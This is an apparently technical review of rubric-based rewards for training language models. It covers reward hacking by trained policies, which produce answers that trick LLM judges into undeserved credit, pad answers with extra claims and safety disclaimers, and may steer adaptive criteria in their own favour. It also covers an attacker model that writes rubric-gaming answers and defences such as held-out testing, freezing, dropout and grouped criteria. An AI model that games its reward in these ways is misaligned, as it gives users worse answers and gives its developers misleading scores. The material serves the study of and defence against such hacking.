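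Systems that prune their criteria can lose standards they already had. Shao and colleagues remove any evolving criterion on which all the answers score the same, including criteria that all of them fail. If every answer copies passages from its sources, for instance, the system deletes a criterion against copying. Suppose the policy meets a standard in 2% of its answers. In a group of eight, the chance that none meets it is $0.98^8$, or about 85%, so the system will probably delete the standard the first time it applies. Had it stayed, about one group in seven would have contained an answer that met it, and GRPO could have started to reinforce such answers.

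Other systems treat failure differently. Guan and colleagues retire a stored criterion when every answer shows the desired behaviour, or when the memory is full and the criterion is among the oldest. *MetaRubric* (2026) goes further. At the end of each stage of training, it moves weight towards the groups of criteria that the policy fails more often, which makes the rubric stricter. So the answers' influence on the criteria doesn't have to favour the policy. Whether it does depends partly on design choices as small as which criteria to delete.

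A comparison answer from the same policy causes a further problem, because it changes along with the answers it is supposed to measure. The summary table shows how. If the anchor has the table and the new answer doesn't, the mark on the new criterion is −2 instead of 2. The score then depends on both answers:

| | Anchor has no table | Anchor has a table |
|---|---|---|
| Answer has no table | −0.75 | −1.17 |
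| Answer has a table | 0.17 | −0.75 |

Adding the table raises the score by 0.92 if the anchor lacks one and by 0.42 if the anchor has one, so training favours tables no matter how common they already are. Once every answer has a table, the answers no longer differ in that respect, so the criterion disappears and the score returns to −0.75. A developer who reads only the latest rubrics will find criteria for correctness and clarity, but nothing that explains why every answer has a table.

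The average reward doesn't help either, because one answer in each of these comparisons gains exactly what the other loses. Apart from the program's checks, the average over all pairs of the policy's answers is therefore always zero, and it would stay at zero even if every answer became worse at the same rate. One version of OnlineRubrics compares with the untrained policy, which keeps such changes visible, but the version that compares with the previous step can miss a gradual change.

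### Hacking criteria that stay the same

Mahmoud and colleagues published the most detailed measurements of reward hacking with rubrics in May 2026. Their criteria were fixed before training, so the model's answers could not change them. The results therefore concern the hacking of fixed criteria, but they suggest what policies might do when they can also affect the criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical or 19,806 scientific prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more reliable GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the grades. On the scientific prompts, the share of newly earned credit that all three rejected rose from 63% to 75% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, less than half the increase on the medical prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 19% and 28%. When the medical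 run with GPT-4o-mini was repeated on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share rose about as much as it had for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36% the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35% the judge inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted something related in place of what the criterion required. These proportions hardly changed during training or between judges, although the weaker judge made about seven times as many such mistakes. The policy got better at producing answers that triggered these mistakes.

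In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three evaluators preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. Their ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers changed:

| | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 4.91 |
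| After training | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of rewarding criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalising criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

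Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria that reward content also tended to contain more incorrect claims. The proportion of incorrect claims did not change, so these answers apparently contained more errors because they contained more claims. These are correlations from single training runs, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't present them as proof that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. But the pattern also appeared, more weakly, when they repeated the analysis on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to faults.

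Criteria drawn from answers could share this imbalance. In OnlineRubrics, every new criterion has to come from one of the two answers, and Rezaei and colleagues instruct the writer to give it a positive weight. Such a criterion can still reward an answer for avoiding something, but a writer who has to start from what an answer contains will probably ask for content quite often. The policy controls what its answers contain, so it could add material that meets existing criteria and also prompts new ones.

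### Catching tricks and rewarding them

A defender of adaptive criteria can reply that the policies in these experiments exploited fixed criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly argues that rubrics a model writes from the prompt alone can omit an essential requirement or state it incompletely, and it gives examples of poor answers that earn full marks as a result. A writer who keeps reading the policy's answers may notice such gaps. The writer that Rezaei and colleagues used produced, among others, a criterion against "over-specification and over-enumeration", which would counter the habit that Mahmoud and colleagues observed.

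Adaptive criteria catch some hacking, but the same writer can catch one trick and reward another, and training responds to each trick separately. Suppose an answer contains a useless feature. The writer has probability $p$ of adding a criterion that rewards the feature and probability $q$ of adding one that penalises it just as heavily. On average, training then favours the feature if $p > q$.

Training produces answers with many different features, so a low error rate at the start may not be reassuring. If a criteria writer reliably penalises 95 of 100 useless features and rewards the other five, training will tend to remove the 95 and spread the five. A developer who tests the writer on ordinary answers will find it right 95% of the time, while the trained policy's answers are full of the features it gets wrong. A fixed rubric also misses some flaws, but it can reward only what its criteria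 already mention. An adaptive rubric can reward things no one had thought of, although it also has another chance to correct the mistake at every step.

A limited search found no experiment that measures how far a policy's answers shift the criteria in its favour. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) and Mahmoud and colleagues both compare a training judge with a stronger one on the same rubric, so they measure undeserved credit under given criteria. The closest evidence on the criteria themselves is Guan and colleagues' audit, in which 39% of the stored criteria were invalid when no frozen model checked them. Of the 192 criteria in that group, 30 conflicted with the facts and 20 made unjustified demands about style or length. Bad criteria can therefore accumulate in a loop, but the audit didn't examine whether the answers had prompted those criteria or benefited from them.

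Scores on outside benchmarks also can't show whether the policy steers criteria in its own favour, because they combine the effects of catching faults, rewarding tricks and ordinary learning. The scores generally rose for the systems that draw criteria from the policy's answers, which suggests that adapting the criteria did more good than harm on those tests.

Guan and colleagues have run half of a suitable experiment. They gave two rubric writers the same three fixed answers to each of 100 questions, and an evaluator preferred the trained writer's criteria in 72% of cases. To measure steering, one would instead keep the writer fixed and change the answers. A developer could save answers from early and late in training, have the same frozen model write criteria from each set, and have the same judge score both sets under both rubrics. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

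| | Criteria from early answers | Criteria from late answers |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Late answers | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The late answers score 0.10 higher than the early answers under the early criteria, which the late answers could not affect. The late criteria are slightly easier overall and raise the early answers' score by 0.05. They raise the late answers' score by 0.20, so 0.15 of that increase is specific to the answers the criteria came from. If the late criteria mainly caught new faults, they should lower the late answers' score, and this difference would be negative.

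A positive figure wouldn't prove steering, because the late answers might have real merits that the early criteria missed. To find out, people who have seen neither rubric would have to compare the early and late answers. If they like the late answers no better than the early criteria predict, the extra 0.15 probably comes from steering. A quicker test, which needs no training, is to add a useless feature to randomly chosen answers, have the writer produce criteria with and without it in view, and see how often the feature raises the score.

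## Which procedures keep the writing of criteria separate from their testing?

A rubric can look good because its writer already knew the label, because it was written from the policy's own answers, or because the judge is easy to fool. Developers have different procedures against each problem. They also have an advantage over scientists who try not to look at their data, because a language model that writes criteria receives only what a program sends it. A developer can therefore withhold a label or an answer completely, unless it was in the model's training data.

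### Testing criteria on other answers

The most direct way to avoid fitting criteria to a known label is to write them from some of the answers to a prompt and test them on others. In the sky example, the writer reads A and B, learns that people prefer A, and proposes the usual three criteria. The developer then adds C, the short blueberry answer, and D, a long and correct answer without a comparison. Suppose people prefer both A and D to C.

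| | A against B (writing) | A against C (test) | D against C (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more | right | right | right |
| Is under 80 words | right | tie | wrong |
| Uses an everyday comparison | right | tie | wrong |
| All three, equal weights | right | right | wrong |

Answer C reveals a weakness in two of the three criteria, because it meets them as well as A does. The last row shows why the developer should test each criterion separately. The complete rubric ranks A above C, but only because of the scattering criterion, and a developer who checked just the total would keep all three. A tie is weaker evidence against a criterion than an error, though, because the scattering criterion would also tie if both answers got the physics right.

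Testing rubrics on new pairs makes a useless one much less likely to survive. If a developer tries five useless rubrics on the pair they came from, and the judge picks at random, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes, as calculated earlier. The chance that at least one of the five gets four new pairs all right is 28%, and with eight new pairs it is 2%. The pairs should not share answers, because results that depend on the same answer aren't independent. Once the developer drops criteria because of the test results, the test pairs no longer count as held-out data, so a reliable accuracy figure requires a third set of answers or a method such as Thresholdout.

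In OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues filter each rubric using the same answers it was written from, though they could have used such a split wherever a prompt had four or more ranked answers. The nearest published method is *Rubrics on Trial*, which creates its own test answers. Starting from the prompt alone, a model proposes one criterion at a time. Another model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits a copy to violate it. It also writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits a copy to meet it. The criterion is added to the rubric only if a model that compares the two versions in each pair prefers the one that meets the criterion both times.

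Reading the criteria is a poor substitute for comparing answers written to satisfy them. In a preliminary experiment, a model added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, and two other models tried to identify the better rubric. They chose correctly in 15% to 72% of cases when they compared the rubrics' text, depending on the model and the benchmark, and in 65% to 91% when they compared answers written to satisfy each rubric. A language model still decides which answer is better, so a preference for polished answers could carry over into the accepted criteria.

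*Rubrics on Trial* also gives a theoretical reason to test criteria this way. Suppose training produces a policy that satisfies the rubric $r$ completely and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original policy $\pi$. The trained policy is then

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x,\ y \text{ satisfies } r),$$

which means that its answers have the same distribution as those answers from the original policy that already satisfied $r$. A developer could compare two rubrics by comparing the quality of such answers, without training anything. But real policies satisfy rubrics only partly and learn to exploit the judge, and the equation leaves out both.

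### Withholding the label or the answers

Hiding the label takes no extra work, but it doesn't fully separate writing criteria from testing them. Chen and colleagues also hide the full answers from the model that writes criteria for RightDiff, but they still use the label to discard examples. Kawabata and Sugawara trained a verifier that can reject a misleading rubric, but it may do so because it would choose the other answer even without the rubric.

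A writer that receives only the prompt avoids these problems, but its criteria may still be poor. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three trained writers of this kind, including the one from OpenRubrics, on nine sets of labelled pairs. GPT-4.1-mini picked the preferred answer 63.9% to 68.5% of the time using their rubrics, and 70.1% of the time using rubrics from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which also saw only the prompt but had received no special training. The trained writers did well on difficult chat prompts but badly on safety and some mathematics, so their training seems to have transferred poorly. They also have only 8 billion parameters, which could account for much of the gap.

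Roy and colleagues measure transfer without labels. They calculate how often a rubric's criteria apply to prompts in the collection they came from, and subtract how often they apply to prompts in a different collection. A large positive difference suggests that the criteria are specific to their source. A small difference is less informative, because a criterion such as "is concise" applies to almost any prompt but may be the wrong criterion for all of them.

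### Do generated and expert criteria move together?

Skalnes and colleagues, whose editing experiment came up earlier, put a number on how closely expert criteria follow generated ones. For edits that make an answer pass every generated criterion, their measure is

$$Q^{+} = \frac{\text{expert criteria met after the edit} - \text{expert criteria met before}}{\text{expert criteria not met before}}.$$

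If an answer meets 6 of 10 expert criteria before the edit and 7 afterwards, $Q^{+}$ is 1/4. They call this interventional transfer. They also run it with edits that make an answer fail, and with the two rubrics swapped.

Opus-5's criteria produced a small gain, 11% of the missing expert criteria, and neither of the other two rubric writers produced a clear gain. Answers edited to fail every generated criterion also stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. Answers edited to fail every expert criterion stopped meeting 40% to 65% of the generated ones.

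The failing edits may exaggerate how much the rubrics have in common, because an answer that breaks a dozen criteria at once is probably bad by any standard. Skalnes and colleagues therefore also edited answers for one criterion at a time. Correcting a failed generated criterion left the results on all expert criteria unchanged in 82% to 87% of cases, while breaking one that the answer had met left them unchanged in only 47% to 57%. The asymmetry therefore does not come only from breaking many criteria at once. It depends on the model that writes and edits the answers, since it did not appear with two of the other models they tried.

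More common checks would not have revealed it. When Skalnes and colleagues compared the wording of generated and expert criteria, or correlated the scores that the two rubrics gave, all three rubric writers looked moderately good and mostly indistinguishable. The wording comparison also depended heavily on the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was about 0.5 with one prompt and as low as 0.1 with a stricter one.

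The same test should also be informative for criteria written from a pair of answers. If someone shortened D to under 80 words and its results on the expert criteria stayed the same, the word-limit criterion would fail the test.

### What preregistration can and cannot fix

Scientists who form a hypothesis after seeing their results face the same temptation as someone who writes criteria after seeing the labels, and many now preregister their studies to avoid it. Mark Rubin, in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, describes preregistration as recording the planned hypotheses, methods and analyses in a time-stamped document before collecting data. In a stricter format, the Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

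*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary psychology papers with the first in 71 Registered Reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Registered Reports plausibly have less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of fixing a hypothesis in advance. Still, psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time. A consistency filter produces an even higher rate of agreement, 100%, because it discards every rubric that disagrees with its label.

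A preregistered test of a rubric would fix the criteria and their weights, the judge and its instructions, the test pairs, how ties are treated, and how many rubrics the developer may try.

Rubin doubts that the order of events matters so much. In *The Costs of HARKing*, he points out that when researchers form a hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as if it had come first, they still have to give a theoretical rationale, which other scientists can judge on its merits. Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, also reject the rule that a test planned in advance is always more convincing. This is close to Keynes's position.

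Mayo accepts part of the argument in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026). She once found out what kind of car had dented hers by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent. She used the dent both to form the hypothesis and to test it, and the test was severe because hardly any other fin would have fitted. A search through a DNA database can work the same way. If one innocent person in a billion would match by chance, a search through a million profiles has only about a one in a thousand chance of producing a false match.

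Criteria rarely fit that closely. A useless criterion matches a single label half the time, so about 20 out of 40 useless criteria will match it. With ten independent pairs, a useless criterion matches every label one time in 1,024, and the chance that any of 40 does is below 4%, provided the developer listed the 40 before looking at the labels. Because real labels contain mistakes, the developer would have to allow some disagreement and use more pairs. So Rubin is right that a hypothesis formed after seeing the results can be well tested, but a single labelled pair is almost never enough to test a rubric well.

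Rubin (2025) also argues that if a preregistered plan lets researchers depart from it when the data seem to require it, nobody knows how many departures there would be if they repeated the study many times. The false positive rate is then unknown, and so is the severity of the test in Mayo's sense. Developers who revise rubrics during training can partly avoid this problem by including in the plan a revision rule specific enough to simulate, such as "Replace a criterion once all eight answers meet it" rather than "Revise the rubric when it looks out of date."

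### Freezing the criteria

The simplest way to stop a policy from influencing its criteria is to finish them before sampling any of the answers they will score. The writer can still read other answers. For one of the rubrics in *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, the untrained policy attempted each of 90 tasks eight times. GPT-5.4 proposed criteria from these 720 attempts. The researchers cut the list to 21, dropping criteria that seldom applied or seldom separated the attempts, and then froze it. Such a list reflects the habits of the untrained policy, but the policy can't increase its reward by changing the list.

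A frozen rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. In *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write scripts, all eight answers got full marks on more and more of the initial criteria. The researchers then continued training from each of three checkpoints for another 20 steps, using either the original rubric or one revised from recent answers, and kept both rubrics fixed. GPT-5.4 graded the scripts on separate, unchanging measures, and the revised rubric's average lead grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that improves the software around a model rather than the model itself. With a fixed rubric, results on the tasks used for improvement rose, but results on held-out tasks fell further behind in later rounds.

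*AMARIS* (2026) separates the value of a better rubric from the value of changing it during training. It compares policies trained with the initial rubric, with a rubric that changed throughout training, and with the final version of that rubric, frozen from the start. On four benchmarks, policies trained with the changing rubric scored 1.7 to 2.3 points higher than those trained with the initial one, but only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than those trained with the frozen final one. The frozen final rubric therefore kept 76% to 91% of the gain.

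This suggests a practical compromise in which a developer lets the criteria adapt during a trial run, checks the result, and then trains a new policy against the frozen final version. If the first policy steered the criteria towards summary tables, the second will inherit that reward, but the developer has a finished list to examine and the second policy can't steer it further. However, *MetaRubric* also examined whether the final rubric would have been enough from the start, and concluded that the order of the revisions was part of what made training work. It had revised between 30% and 61% of the criteria, depending on the task, so its final rubrics may have suited a trained policy much better than an untrained one.

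Another option is to start using new criteria one step after writing them, so that no answer gains directly from the criteria it prompted. The policy and its criteria could still drift together.

### A permanent core

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) recommends keeping general requirements such as factuality and safety throughout training and letting only detailed items change. Shao and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues both keep some criteria fixed in this way. Fixed criteria limit how far the standard can move. Scores on them also remain comparable across checkpoints, whereas a rising score under changing criteria could mean better answers or easier criteria.

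The survey cites a theoretical result against relying on fixed criteria alone, which is that for any finite set of criteria, some possible true reward is entirely uncorrelated with the set. This is a weaker argument against fixed criteria than it seems, because a training run with changing criteria also uses only finitely many, so the result applies to them too. According to the survey, how to tell whether a revision improves the rubric or merely overfits the current policy is an open problem.

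### Borrowing answers from stronger models

Criteria can also come from answers that the policy had no part in writing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, begin with a mathematical argument for using very good ones. Suppose the quality of the original policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward puts them in a possibly wrong order without changing that spread. If $f$ turns true quality into reward and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the original policy, the trained policy's true quality is a weighted average,

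$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad \text{with weights} \quad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}.$$

The weight $w(u)$ is far larger for answers with a high reward $u$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. So a rubric that ranks bad answers correctly but doesn't separate good answers from excellent ones is of little use once training is under way. An untrained policy rarely produces excellent answers, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models.

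GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt. In each round, the system scores a pool of the stronger models' answers, picks the top two, and has GPT-4.1 add or refine criteria to tell them apart. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention urgent imaging. The finished rubric stays fixed while Qwen3-8B-Base trains. The first three columns below show how often (in per cent) GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of Qwen3-8B.

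| Source of the criteria | General | Medical | Finance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 0.300 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 0.291 |
| One pair from a stronger model | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and also judged the results, so the first three columns partly measure how well the policy learned to produce answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly. The HealthBench score is better evidence because it uses physicians' criteria. Some of the gain may also come from giving the process access to stronger models. Policies that only imitated the stronger model's answers won 35.9% of the general comparisons and 25.8% of the medical ones, more than policies trained with prompt-only criteria.

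In longer runs, policies trained with the simpler rubrics improved early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with the refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

### Attacking the rubric before the policy does

Yang and colleagues look for the policy's likely tricks in advance. Their method, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric written from the prompt and repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

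1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task in some serious way.
2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks.
3. A second model, which sees neither the criteria nor the score, confirms that the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

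In one example, the rubric checked only whether the answer named Paris as the capital of France, and the attacker's answer put Paris in Asia. Step 3 matters most for keeping writing and testing apart, because the rubric can't influence the model that judges whether the answer is bad. But that model is the same underlying model as the attacker and the repairer, so a mistake all three share will go unnoticed.

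The repaired rubrics picked the preferred answer in 77.1% of the labelled pairs, compared with 70.1% before repair and 74.0% for rubrics that Yang and colleagues made with the *Chasing the Tail* method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. The number of criteria hardly changed, so longer rubrics don't explain the gain.

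Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on 2,000 prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% with repaired ones. On the difficult part of HealthBench, which was not used to write the rubrics, the corresponding average scores were 28.9, 29.6 and 32.2. These gains are modest, and GPT-4.1, which judged both tests, is from the same family as GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the training rewards. Yang and colleagues did not track whether the trained policies found faults that the attacker had missed.

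### Removing criteria at random

Even a carefully tested rubric gives the policy a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

On average, removing criteria at random only shrinks an answer's advantage, and GRPO's scaling largely cancels that change. The removal also adds noise, which is greatest when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on one heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broad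 improvement.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in the experiments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded the policies on tests from other sources. The table shows Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria removed | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
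| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline without preventing it. On the medical test, the ordinary policy at its best was better than either dropout policy late in training, so a developer who could afford regular checks by the stronger judge might do as well by stopping ordinary training early. Dropout is attractive because that judge costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly more harm than good. If two criteria express the same requirement, removing them together works better, because otherwise one usually remains and rewards the same trick.

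*Rubric Dropout* also tested giving more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ most. With this weighting, the late medical score was 27.0, lower than with no intervention. In DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues rank their evolving criteria by a similar measure, so this result is a reason to doubt that part of their method.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the usual way of adding up criteria. When each criterion earns credit separately, a policy can fail to send a patient to hospital and make up the loss with advice that nobody requested. The proposed alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, the reward is

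$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k},$$

so one failure loses the credit for the whole group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its credit.

The table shows medical results for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Appropriateness is scored on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. Coverage is scored on HealthBench's criteria for each question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in training, graded both.

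| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while limiting length recovered almost none. The groups may not be essential, since a judge that read the whole list and gave a single score did equally well. On science questions, however, only the rewritten groups made much difference. Every trained policy in the table remains far less appropriate than the untrained one, because the reward still adds up the groups' scores and extra material still raises the total.

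Grouping also gives a bad criterion more influence. If the three sky criteria form one group, the blueberry answer's score correctly falls from 0.67 to 0, but D's score also falls, from 0.33 to 0, because the word limit now cancels the credit for correct physics. Criteria written from a pair of answers should therefore pass a test on other answers before anyone groups them.

### Costs and untested combinations

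| Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Testing on other answers | More labelled answers for every prompt |
| Withholding the label | The writer may reward the wrong side of a difference |
| Interventional transfer | Expert criteria, and a new edit of each answer for every test |
| Freezing the criteria | New faults go unpunished, and a trial run delays training |
| Permanent core with new criteria | 40 judge calls per step instead of 32, in the set-up that *EvoRubrics* describes for OnlineRubrics |
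| Stronger models' answers | Up to 16 extra answers per prompt, and no criteria for faults that only the policy has |
| Attack and repair | Several rounds of model calls per prompt, before training starts |
| Dropout | No extra judge calls, but rubrics need enough criteria to spare |
| Criteria in groups | One rewriting per prompt, and slightly worse results where breadth is the aim |

These procedures address different failures, so combining them would make sense, but the studies mostly test them one at a time. Yang and colleagues call their repairs complementary to dropout and to criteria that change during training, though they report no run that combines them. Dropout would pair well with criteria drawn from the policy's own answers. It would probably slow steering without stopping it, because it removes criteria that reward a useless feature as often as criteria that penalise it.

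The largest gap is that nobody seems to have tested the effect of the label on its own. An experiment could do this without a training run by giving one writer the label, withholding it from another, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their criteria on new answers to the same prompts.
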